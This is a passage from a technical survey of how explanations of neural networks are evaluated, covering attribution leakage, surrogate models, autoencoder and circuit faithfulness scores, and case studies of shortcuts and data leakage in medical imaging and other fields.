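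Different scores can also rank the same heatmap methods differently, as the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) finds for ROAR, a related test called ROAD, insertion and deletion. It also cites a deliberately absurd heatmap, Fake-CAM, that can outscore leading methods on existing measures. The survey attributes much of the problem to altered inputs that differ from the training images. That is probably right, but some disagreement would remain even if the altered inputs matched the training images perfectly, because deletion and insertion measure different things. In the review with two sufficient phrases, restoring one phrase restores the model's confidence, while deleting only that phrase barely changes it. A good average score on a test set also does not remove the limit that the impossibility theorem places on complete and linear attributions.

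### Explanations that give away the label

Jethani and colleagues found that an excerpt selected using an attribution can predict the label better than the whole input does. The problem affects class-dependent methods, whose scores depend on the class being explained. These include integrated gradients, SHAP and several other popular methods.

Their example is a hospital discharge summary from which a model predicts a 55% chance that the patient will be readmitted. The summary says that the patient "denies chest pain". If the excerpt omits "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%. A method that explains the class "readmitted" may omit the word because it counts against that class.

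Now add a patient with a similar summary who was not readmitted. A method that explains "not readmitted" will keep "denies" and drop the alarming words, and the chance of no readmission may also appear to be 80%. Suppose 55% of such patients return to hospital. Researchers often score predictions by the average logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, where values nearer zero are better. The full summaries score about −0.69 and the excerpts about −0.22. The excerpts look far more informative only because the method already knew the outcome when it chose them. This is label leakage, and in symbols it occurs when

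$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log F(y \mid x_{\text{top}})\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[\log F(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $F$ is the true probability of the label $y$, $x$ is the full input and $x_{\text{top}}$ its top-scored part. Jethani and colleagues prove that class-dependent methods can satisfy this inequality, and that no method which sees only the input can.

They looked for the effect in electrocardiograms, photographs of retinas and discharge summaries. For each dataset, they trained one evaluation network on inputs with random parts masked, so that incomplete inputs resembled its training data and it could not adapt to any one attribution method. They then gave it increasing amounts of each test case, starting with the highest-scored parts. On all three datasets, the network did better with part of the input than with all of it when many of the seven class-dependent methods they tested were used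 to explain the true label.

An imperfect evaluation network could produce the same pattern if it handled short inputs better than long ones. Jethani and colleagues estimated the size of this effect using two methods that cannot leak the label on average. Scores for these methods also rose slightly above the full-input level in places, and this excess can only come from error in the evaluation network. It was smaller than the excess for the class-dependent methods, which suggests that leakage was the main cause of the latter.

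Their remedy is to choose parts that preserve the probabilities of all the classes together. A set of parts $s$ gets the value

$$v(s) = -D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x_s)\big)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities given only those parts, $x_s$, depart from the probabilities given everything. Keeping the summary at 55% requires keeping "denies" along with the alarming words. They call such methods distribution-aware.

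A simpler precaution is to explain the class the network predicts instead of the true one. This stops the true label from leaking on average, but the explanation can still make the prediction look more certain than it is. Jethani and colleagues compared the approaches this way. On electrocardiograms, the best distribution-aware method and the best class-dependent one were virtually tied, at −0.068 and −0.069. The distribution-aware method was ahead on retinas, at −1.400 against −1.443, and class-dependent methods were slightly ahead on discharge summaries, at −0.614 against −0.618. There is no obvious winner, since the distribution-aware method that did best on electrocardiograms was second from bottom on retinas.

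Even without leakage, a single ranking cannot always give the best set of features at every size. If two features are decisive together but weak separately, and a third is nearly decisive alone, then the third is the best single feature but the other two are the best pair, so no ranking can give both. The evaluation network also learns to predict the true label, so, like ROAR, it measures how well the parts predict the disease more directly than how the original network used them.

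### Simple models that imitate a network

Another way to explain a network is to train a simple model, called a surrogate, to reproduce its outputs. A natural score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. Eshbaugh (2025) asked in *Faithful to What?* whether a surrogate with a high score also predicts the real outcome well.

Eshbaugh trained a neural network and a linear model to predict medical insurance costs, and a linear surrogate to predict the network's outputs. The surrogate matched the network's outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.92. Against the actual costs, $R^2$ was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for the linear model and 0.67 for the surrogate. The 8% of variance in the network's outputs that the surrogate missed evidently included what made the network better than a linear model.

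The surrogate also did much worse than the ordinary linear model, which is a bit odd. If the surrogate was the best linear imitation of the network and all the scores came from the same data, a gap of 0.11 implies that most of the network's error was linear, and so easy to correct. The network may have been poorly fitted, or the surrogate may not have been the best linear imitation. I would not read much into the exact size of the gap.

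A second dataset, on California house prices, shows the same separation without that oddity. Eshbaugh trained the network only on the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate matched the network's predictions with an $R^2$ of roughly 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth. The surrogate's errors on actual prices were larger than the network's in the middle range but smaller in the richest tenth, because the network had become much less accurate there.

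A high score supports conclusions about the network on data like the data used for the comparison, but not about what drives insurance costs. The missing 8% is more worrying for debugging, because a shortcut that affects only a few cases could fall entirely within it.

### Scoring explanations of a network's inside

With sparse autoencoders, researchers can replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and see how much worse the network gets. Suppose a language model has a loss of 3.0 on ordinary text. With the layer's activations set to zero the loss is 7.0, and with the reconstruction it is 3.4. The share of loss recovered is

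$$\frac{7.0 - 3.4}{7.0 - 3.0} = 0.9$$

(Some papers word the definition so that it gives the share lost, which would be 0.1.)

A score of 0.9 makes the autoencoder look better than it is. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next word, so a rise of 0.4 means that this probability typically falls by about a third. The score also depends on how much the zeros raise the loss. If they had raised it to 11.0, the same reconstruction would have scored 0.95.

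Checking the outputs is still much better than checking only how closely the reconstruction resembles the original activations. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a network classified with 100% accuracy and rebuilt its activations from concepts extracted by an existing method. For pictures of trains, accuracy fell to 40%. A small error in the activations can cause a large error in the output if the last layer is sensitive to changes in that direction. Their own method penalises changes in the network's predictions while extracting concepts, and it kept accuracy at 100% for every class in that comparison.

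A circuit is a small set of internal parts that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score circuits for making verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the measure $m$ is the difference between the scores it gives the two words. To test a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average activation and calculate

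$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate part set to its average. If $m$ is 4.0 for the whole model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. Their completeness score uses the same formula but averages out the circuit and keeps the rest. If $m$ is then 0.4, the score is 0.1, and lower is better, because little of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

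In Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, about 200 neurons (the model's own units) gave near-perfect values on both scores. When Arora and colleagues picked neurons using integrated gradients, circuits of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder latents, but a different attribution method removed this difference. The test sentences all followed four simple templates, with 40 held-out pairs for each. The scores therefore support a claim about which neurons handle agreement in sentences of that kind, and those neurons may do other things elsewhere.

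### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic explained single outputs, such as the model's next word after "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. It imitates what some of the model's layers compute, using latents that can each contribute to several later layers. They then built an attribution graph that links the words of the prompt, the active latents and the output, and shows how strongly each influences the next. Error nodes in the graph represent what the transcoder failed to reproduce.

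Two scores measure error in the graph, and higher scores mean less of it. The completeness score is the share of influence on the important nodes that comes from latents or prompt words instead of error nodes. The replacement score is stricter, because it is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through any error node. For one prompt, the graph scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. A graph from simpler transcoders, one for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

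Path length probably explains why the two graphs have similar completeness scores but very different replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. If 80% of the influence survives each step, about 60% remains after 2.3 steps, while at 78% per step, about 40% remains after 3.7. These rough estimates are close to the reported replacement scores.

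The full graphs are far too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. For one prompt about an acronym, they report how completeness falls as the graph shrinks:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This is one of the few places where the tradeoff between how much an explanation captures and how easy it is to use has been quantified. The default setting produces the 55-node graph.

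These scores leave a good deal out. The graphs take as given where the model directs its attention, meaning which earlier words it draws information from, and do not explain why. The error nodes also guarantee that the graph reproduces the model's output exactly on its prompt, so the match is no evidence that the mechanism is right. Without the error nodes, the best transcoder for a small 18-layer model led to the same next word in 50% of cases. (Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude the boring ones.)

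Researchers test a graph's proposed mechanisms by changing latents in the original model. When one model answered 36 + 59, some latents responded to numbers ending in 6. Suppressing them changed the answer from 95 to 98, while the part of the graph that tracks the rough size of the sum stayed mostly intact. Across many pairs of latents, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier latent. One layer after a change, the graph's underlying model and the original responded in fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew significantly over later layers. A graph with high scores is a good source of hypotheses, but each important link still needs its own experiment.

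### Checks with random networks

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when the network's weights are randomised. Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps this way in 2018, and some gradient-based methods produced heatmaps that looked much the same afterwards. Such a heatmap may trace the outlines of the object in the picture, but it reveals little about the network. The check is now routine, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* describes a common version that adds random noise to the network's layers.

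Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 latents from each autoencoder, another language model wrote a description of what the latent responds to. The same model was then given passages with some words marked, and used the description to judge whether those were the words that activate the latent.

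In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. A control that gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared scored near chance, so the test can detect the absence of any structure, but it doesn't reliably distinguish learned structure from structure that was already in the text. A random network gives the same word the same representation each time, so a latent can respond only to "Tuesday", which makes it very easy to describe.

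Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks with another measure. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts. In random networks, they still responded to only one or a few words. A high description score therefore supports the claim that the description predicts where the latent is active. To claim that the latent reflects something the network learned, a researcher needs to compare it with a random network or show that changing it affects the output. Researchers can further test these methods by planting a shortcut and checking whether any of them points to it.

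### How many neurons have one main job

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret, and Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding. In late 2026, several researchers argued that this view was too pessimistic.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand 2 to 4%. Cammarata recalls that a 2023 project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

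Better tools and newer models account for some of the change, but the definition of "one job" also matters a lot. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that counts as one job is a judgment call. Cammarata says the figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on these judgments, and gives about 97% for small samples of strong activations.

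Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, look at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. For example, one neuron adds "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the author of a Gospel (John the Evangelist). They find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's general view but doesn't confirm the 90% figure, because it counts individual occasions, and a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions without ever contributing both at once.

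Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, test whether written descriptions of neurons predict their activations. A model given a description was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages that make the neuron fire, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and substituted activations that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage where the neuron fires strongly. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in part of the network raised its loss by only 2.9%.

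That last result came from a single model. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each word or part of a word, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The study did not test the 90% estimate, which still needs an independent check by people who do their own labeling of the neurons.

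Even if nearly all neurons turn out to be legible, nobody can read 286,000 of them as an explanation. An engineer would still have to find the few that carry a shortcut. Anthropic's interpretability team has been moving towards that narrower kind of search. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that the team had shifted away from its long-standing aim of decomposing whole networks and now gives more of its effort to finding the causes of particular unwanted behaviours.

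## Shortcuts that explanations exposed in real datasets

A faithful explanation helps with debugging only if someone learns about a fault from it. Evidence that this happens usually comes from case reports, in which researchers explain a model that seems to work, notice something odd and confirm it with an experiment. The most famous cases date from 2016 to 2022, and later accounts of some omit important details.

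### The copyright tag on the horses

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare programs for recognising 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that computes statistics of small image patches and passes them to a linear classifier. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses. Their average precision, a score for ranking pictures of horses above other pictures, was 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the older model.

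Lapuschkin and colleagues explained both with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the class score and shares it out backwards through the model:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the share held by unit $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is the amount unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit whose share is 8, they receive 6 and 2. The procedure ends at the pixels, whose scores add up to the class score.

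The deep network's heatmaps highlighted horses and riders, while the older model's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag from the same online archive. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the older model no longer classified it as a horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older model classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network's output.

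Delzer and Bender cite this standard example of a shortcut in a discussion of deep networks, but the model was not a deep network. They also cite a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately made this classifier faulty to see whether people would notice. They chose training pictures in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not.

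Without the heatmaps that exposed the tag, comparing the two models' scores would not have singled out the horses. The older model was about 12 points worse than the deep network on average over all 20 classes but only about one point worse on horses, which looks suspicious in hindsight. However, the gap was even smaller for sofas, and the older model was slightly ahead on chairs.

### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

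Looking through thousands of heatmaps is slow, and people get used to seeing what they expect. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can look at a few from each group:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells, adding up the scores within each cell.
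3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and divide the resulting web of links into clusters.
4. Look at examples from any cluster that stands apart, and judge whether the model has a good reason for treating those images alike.

The number of clusters comes from the matrix $L = D - W$. An entry of $W$ is 1 if two heatmaps are linked and 0 otherwise, and the diagonal of $D$ holds the number of links each heatmap has. $L$ has one eigenvalue of exactly zero for every group with no links to the others. Real groups usually have a few stray links between them, so the number of clusters is instead the number of eigenvalues close to zero before a jump. The second-smallest eigenvalue can also be used to rank classes for inspection, starting with the lowest, because a low value means that a class's heatmaps nearly split into separate groups; for the older model, this ranking put horses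 first.

The horse heatmaps formed four clusters. The model relied on the horse and rider in one cluster, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the tag in the remaining two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. Clustering the photographs instead of the heatmaps did not separate out the tagged ones. SpRAy does not identify which features are valid reasons for a classification, so a person still has to judge that a horse is a better reason than a tag.

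SpRAy also exposed a fault in the deep network that nobody had known about, which makes this finding better evidence for the method. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had filled the space above and below wide photographs by copying the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, and in one cluster the heatmaps highlighted them. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this.

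A longer version of the paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), describes the follow-up test. Filling the strips with random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, while filling them with plain sky blue lowered it far less. Sky-blue strips also raised the aeroplane score of pictures without aeroplanes. The network did not depend mainly on the strips. The paper leaves the repair to future versions of the model and its preprocessing.

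SpRAy was well suited to finding the tag and the strips because each sits in roughly the same place in every affected picture. A cue that moves around would produce heatmaps with little in common when compared cell by cell. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy works poorly on complex cues and very rare groups.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays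 from Indiana.

The internal figure was already suspicious because the same network scored lower on each hospital's X-rays alone, with an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai's and 0.733 on NIH's. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so knowing the hospital helps a lot in predicting pneumonia. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined collection came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. Suppose a rule uses only the hospital and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Among pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, it orders about 73% correctly and ties on another 25%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule after outside reviewers had seen the work.

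The heatmaps came from a separate network that Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps highlighted the corners of the image and a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. A pneumonia network could have used the same cues, but these heatmaps don't show whether one did. Covering the token would probably not have helped much, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

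A more direct test left the images alone and changed how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Zech and colleagues drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each place, always with pneumonia in 5% overall:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

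The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they were trained on, but this advantage disappeared on the Indiana images. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, and it doesn't depend on any explanation method. The exact results for Indiana are less certain because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

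*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a later attempt to fix the problem by training a network to be insensitive to whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The network did better than an ordinary one at an outside hospital.

### COVID-19 and the markers on the film

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the typical set-up with 408 positive X-rays, collected largely from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources could therefore predict the label. The network did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but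 lost half of its performance on X-rays from Spain.

To find the cause of that loss, DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left-right markers, the image edges, the patient's shoulders and arrows drawn on the image.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and back again, which gives something close to a counterfactual explanation. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness at the borders. Because it had learned how the two collections differ rather than how the classifier works, they ran the altered images through the classifier, which reliably changed its answer.

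Next they edited images by hand. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative one by about a million and divided the odds for the positive one by about 280. Because any clumsy edit can disturb a network's output, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control. None of these lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. The result comes from a single pair of images, so it shows that the marker can have a huge effect but not how large the effect usually is.

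A second dataset had the same problem, even though its positive and negative cases came from similar hospitals in the same region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues also make a good argument against relying only on tests at other hospitals, because some shortcuts carry over. For instance, their networks used the patient's position, which differed between positive and negative cases in both datasets. A network can therefore keep part of its accuracy at a new hospital for the wrong reason, and a heatmap might reveal this when the accuracy does not. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they inferred it without measuring how much the surviving shortcuts contributed. They recommend better data collection but do not offer a corrected network.

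### Scanners and network traffic

The hip-fracture case is often cited alongside these, though its main evidence comes from matched test sets. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley and colleagues (2019) trained a network that detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A network could also identify the scanner model from the X-ray, with an AUC of 1.00. When they matched test patients with and without fractures on traits such as age and sex, the AUC for fractures fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital variables, including the scanner, it fell to 0.52, which is about chance.

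This method needs a record of the scanner and every other variable that might matter, but not a heatmap. It gives a clearer answer than a heatmap because traces of a scanner can be spread over the whole image. However, it can't separate the scanner's effect from the effects of the other hospital variables.

Heatmaps also suit network traffic less well, where the input may be a long row of bytes or a table of measurements. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) used surrogate decision trees instead. Its tool, Trustee, trains a tree on the model's answers, finds the examples on which the tree and the model disagree, adds them to the tree's training data with the model's answers as labels, and repeats. It then prunes the tree to the few branches that handle most of the traffic, so that a network engineer can read it.

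If a tree of three or four questions reproduces nearly all of a complicated model's answers, an engineer can check whether the questions are sensible. Jacobs and colleagues applied this to published models and found several that relied on shortcuts. One neural network, meant to recognise traffic from virtual private networks, used traces of how the researchers had recorded the data. Like Eshbaugh's linear surrogates, the tree may miss part of what the model does, and pruning makes this more likely. When two cues always occur together, the tree may also pick the one the model ignores.

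In chemistry, several groups trained networks on the structures of drug molecules bound to proteins, and the networks predicted binding strength fairly well. *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* (2024) reports that control calculations and explanations later showed that the networks had largely memorised the drug molecules. Memorisation worked because similar molecules often bind to the same proteins about equally strongly.

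### Hiding the part that matters

In all these cases someone had to recognise a suspicious cue. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Mask of Truth* by hiding the part of the image that a doctor would need and measuring how well a network still did. They studied five conditions, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and effusion (fluid around the lungs), in 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained separate networks on full images, images without the lungs and images with only the lungs. A lung-shaped cut-out still reveals the outline of the lungs, so they repeated the last two with a rectangle.

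Networks given only the edges of the image, outside the rectangle, still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored between 0.60 and 0.77. So the edges contained more information than these three facts.

Because retraining on masked images has the same limit as ROAR, Sourget and colleagues also showed masked images to the networks they had trained on full ones. For all five conditions, these networks did better with the lungs masked out than with only the lungs visible. The exact scores are hard to interpret because both kinds of masked image were unfamiliar to the networks, but the order is the opposite of what would be expected if they relied mainly on the lungs.

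Some conditions do show outside the lungs, since the heart, for instance, is still visible when only the lungs are hidden. To see how much this could explain, a radiology resident examined 75 images under different kinds of masking. In the images without lungs, the resident found 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of them an enlarged heart. Only one person read the images, but the gap is large. On X-rays from NIH, the scores of the networks trained on images without lungs fell to between 0.51 and 0.63, which suggests that most of what they had learned was specific to the Spanish collection.

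SHAP heatmaps identified one of the cues, a pacemaker that raised the score for an enlarged heart. In other cases, they highlighted edges of the image where nobody could see anything relevant. The masking test revealed the general fault but not most of its causes.

The same test gave a reassuring result on photographs of the retina. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors recognise partly from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.58 or lower with the disc hidden, 0.78 with only the disc visible, and 0.68 with the full image. SHAP heatmaps highlighted the disc, but also the rim of the photograph, which differs between cameras.

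Both results can be misleading because they show which region the network uses, but not which features within it. The proper sign of glaucoma is the size of the cup, a hollow in the disc, relative to the whole disc, not the size of the disc alone. Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, and the network trained on discs then separated the two classes perfectly. This suggests that it used size, but the evidence is a little indirect. A larger opening also shows more of the surrounding retina, and the network may have responded to the size of the opening rather than the disc.

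### Misses, false alarms and simpler checks

Researchers publish a case when they find a shortcut. They rarely report how many heatmaps looked fine on a faulty network, so nobody can calculate from the published cases how often explanations miss a shortcut. One method missed the aeroplane strips, and the team found them only because it tried a second method.

Heatmaps of any kind probably miss some faults. If a network relied on the overall sharpness of chest X-rays, for example, its heatmap might cover the lungs. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a check for cues like this, which have no particular location. It uses "detective" networks, each of which responds to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If a detective can separate the positive from the negative cases in a dataset, that property is a possible shortcut. The check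 revealed differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative cases in COVIDx, a popular public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but none in three collections that medical professionals had put together.

We can learn even less from these cases about false alarms, because researchers rarely report a highlighted image corner that turned out not to matter. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) give some idea of the risk in *SHORTKIT-ML*. They tested 12 automatic shortcut detectors on artificial data that contained no shortcut, and three flagged one every time. One of the three was an explanation method that looks for a small set of inputs sufficient for the model's output.

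When Cajas and colleagues applied 13 detectors to seven networks on a large set of chest X-rays, between six and eight of the detectors flagged the patient's sex. Excluding the three unreliable detectors, between three and five of the remaining ten did. A correct alarm shows that the network's activations contain information about sex, but its diagnoses may not depend on it. Testing that would require changing the information and checking whether the diagnosis changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

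Simpler checks found, or could have found, several of the faults. Researchers found the pneumonia problem by ranking X-rays by hospital and the hip-fracture problem by using a matched test set. Anyone who checked the sources of the COVID-19 images could have predicted problems there too. The copyright tag and the blue strips are the strongest evidence that explanations are useful, because nobody had thought to record either feature.

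## Data leakage in published studies and the checks that reveal it

Data leakage rarely leaves anything as odd as a copyright tag in a picture, so researchers have mostly found it by rereading published papers and rerunning their code. Kapoor and Narayanan sort the faults into eight types. Four concern test data that are not properly separate from the training data, one concerns inputs the model should not have, and three concern test cases that differ from the cases a paper makes claims about. The table illustrates each type and gives a check that can expose it. (The chaplain comes from Nakayama and colleagues.)

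| Type | Illustration | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Measuring accuracy on the training patients | Hold data back |
| Preprocessing on all the data | Copying cases of a rare disease before the split, so that copies land on both sides | Refit every step on the training data only |
| Selecting inputs on all the data | Picking the genes that best separate all patients, then testing on some of them | Refit every step on the training data only |
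| Duplicates | The same scan under two file names | Search for copies |
| Illegitimate inputs | Predicting death from a hospital chaplain's blessing | Attributions, or reading the list of inputs |
| Temporal leakage | Training on data from 2010 to "predict" 2005 | Split by date |
| Dependence between training and test cases | Proteins of one family on both sides | Split by person, family or site |
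| Sampling bias in the test set | Leaving borderline cases out of a test for autism | Test on the intended population |

### How many papers leakage affects

In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, from 17 fields, that reported leakage in a total of 294 papers. They keep a longer list on a Princeton University project page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. At its last update, in May 2024, the list had 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers. It covers all kinds of machine learning, not only deep networks.

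The total depends heavily on where people have looked. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648 papers. Twenty of the reviews give the number of papers they examined, and they found faults in 560 out of 1,014, or 55%. This rate is probably too high for machine learning in general, because people tend to review fields they already worry about. But most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they will have missed some faults. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that the total of about 650 is a vast underestimate.

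### Rerunning the civil-war studies

Kapoor and Narayanan reran studies that predict civil wars to find out whether the faults had changed any conclusions, since counting faulty papers doesn't reveal this. Several studies had reported that complex models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), do far better than logistic regression, a simple and much older method.

Kapoor and Narayanan's search returned 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, used separate test data and shared complete code and data. All four of the papers that claimed an advantage for complex models had leakage, and the other eight did not. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the four papers. In the fourth, the gap in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

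Three of the four papers mishandled missing data. One filled in the gaps in the training and test data together, and two misused a dataset whose gaps someone had already filled. If a country's income for 1994 is missing, for example, and a program estimates it from everything else in the row, including whether a war began that year, the estimate contains information about the outcome that a flexible model can use. The fourth paper used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers.

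Some of the other studies had the simpler problem of too few positive cases in their test data to measure performance precisely. One had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data, so the 95% confidence interval for its AUC of 0.85 ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

### Brain scans split by slice

An MRI scan is a stack of images, and many researchers train networks on single slices. If they split the slices at random into training and test sets, nearly identical neighbouring slices from one person's brain end up in both.

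Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured the effect by training the same networks with both kinds of split. These are the test accuracies of one of their three networks:

| Task | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, 200 people | 66.0% | 94.2% |
| Alzheimer's, 34 people | 54.4% | 99.2% |
| Parkinson's, 200 people | 48.2% | 94.0% |
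| Random labels, 200 people | 53.4% | 95.9% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where Yagis and colleagues gave each person a random label, "patient" or "healthy", so there was nothing about disease to learn. The network still reached 96% accuracy when they split the data by slice, because it could recognise the people. The result for 34 people is also worrying, because small datasets are common in medicine and the leak more than made up for the lack of data.

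The fall from 94% to 66% may be larger than usual. The network fitted its training slices almost perfectly, and Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that less overfitting might have raised its accuracy on new people. Another team they cite had a smaller but still large drop, from 100% when the data were split by slice to 79% when they were split by person.

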